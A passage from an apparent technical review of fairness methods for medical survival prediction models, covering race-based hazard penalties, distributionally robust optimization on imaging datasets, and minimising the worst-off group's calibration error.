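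The penalty for unequal hazards helped Black patients even though their survival was worse than that of White patients. The plain model had underestimated the risk of Black patients in its high-risk category. Black patients were also younger (a median age of 60, against 63 for White patients), so a model without race may have given them lower hazards on average. In that case, equalising the average hazards would have raised their predicted risk towards its true level. Recalibration by group would have addressed the underestimate directly, but the study didn't test it.

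The calibration figures are hard to trust. An average error of about 44 points across all patients would make the predicted survival probabilities useless. The plain model's overall Brier score was 0.287, while giving everyone a 50% chance of survival at every time would score 0.25. Either the probabilities or the calculations seem to be badly wrong. The concordance results are more credible because they don't depend on the baseline hazard, but the paper doesn't describe a test set separate from the training and validation sets.

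In a broader test, Pham and colleagues applied five fairness methods to a neural network that predicted death in hospital from chest X-rays, Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and late macular degeneration from photographs of the retina. The methods included rebalancing the data, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and learning image features that don't reveal the patient's group. Pham and colleagues allowed each method to lose up to 5% of the plain model's accuracy on validation data.

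None of the methods was significantly better than the plain model across all the comparisons. They tended to help where the groups' data differed most. In the retinal data, for example, DRO reduced the concordance gap between racial groups from 11.1 points to 7.0. Where the data differed less, the methods sometimes increased the gap. Rebalancing the brain scans by sex increased the gap in another ranking measure, the time-dependent AUC, from 7 points to 34.

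DRO reduced the concordance gap in all eight combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, but overall concordance fell in seven of them. On the chest X-rays, it also increased the Brier score gaps between age, race and sex groups by 31% to 92%. The main results give only gaps and overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a gap shrank because one group's predictions improved or because another's got worse.

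### Minimising the worst group's error

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that strictly enforcing equal performance can harm every group. *Fairness in Survival Outcome Prediction for Medical Treatments* argues that cancer models should instead minimise error for the worst-off group, and tests this by choosing which patients to train on.

Suppose three models have these calibration errors, in percentage points:

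| Model | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

Requiring equal errors would select model 2, which is worse than model 1 for the larger group and no better for the smaller one. Minimising the worst group's error selects model 3. Without model 3, models 1 and 2 would tie under this second rule, so it also needs a tie-break based on lower errors in the other groups.

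Worst-group training can still focus on the wrong group if some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. A perfectly calibrated prediction of 50% has a higher Brier score than one of 10%. A group with a 50% risk could therefore have the worst score even if nobody could improve its predictions with the available data.

The Cox loss has a similar problem because it tends to be larger for groups whose deaths come early, even if the model predicts equally well for everyone. If every patient has the same predicted hazard, a death among 100 patients still at risk adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the loss, while a death among 10 adds 2.3. A better target is the group whose error is furthest above what a good model trained for that group could achieve, though that achievable error is hard to estimate when the group is small.
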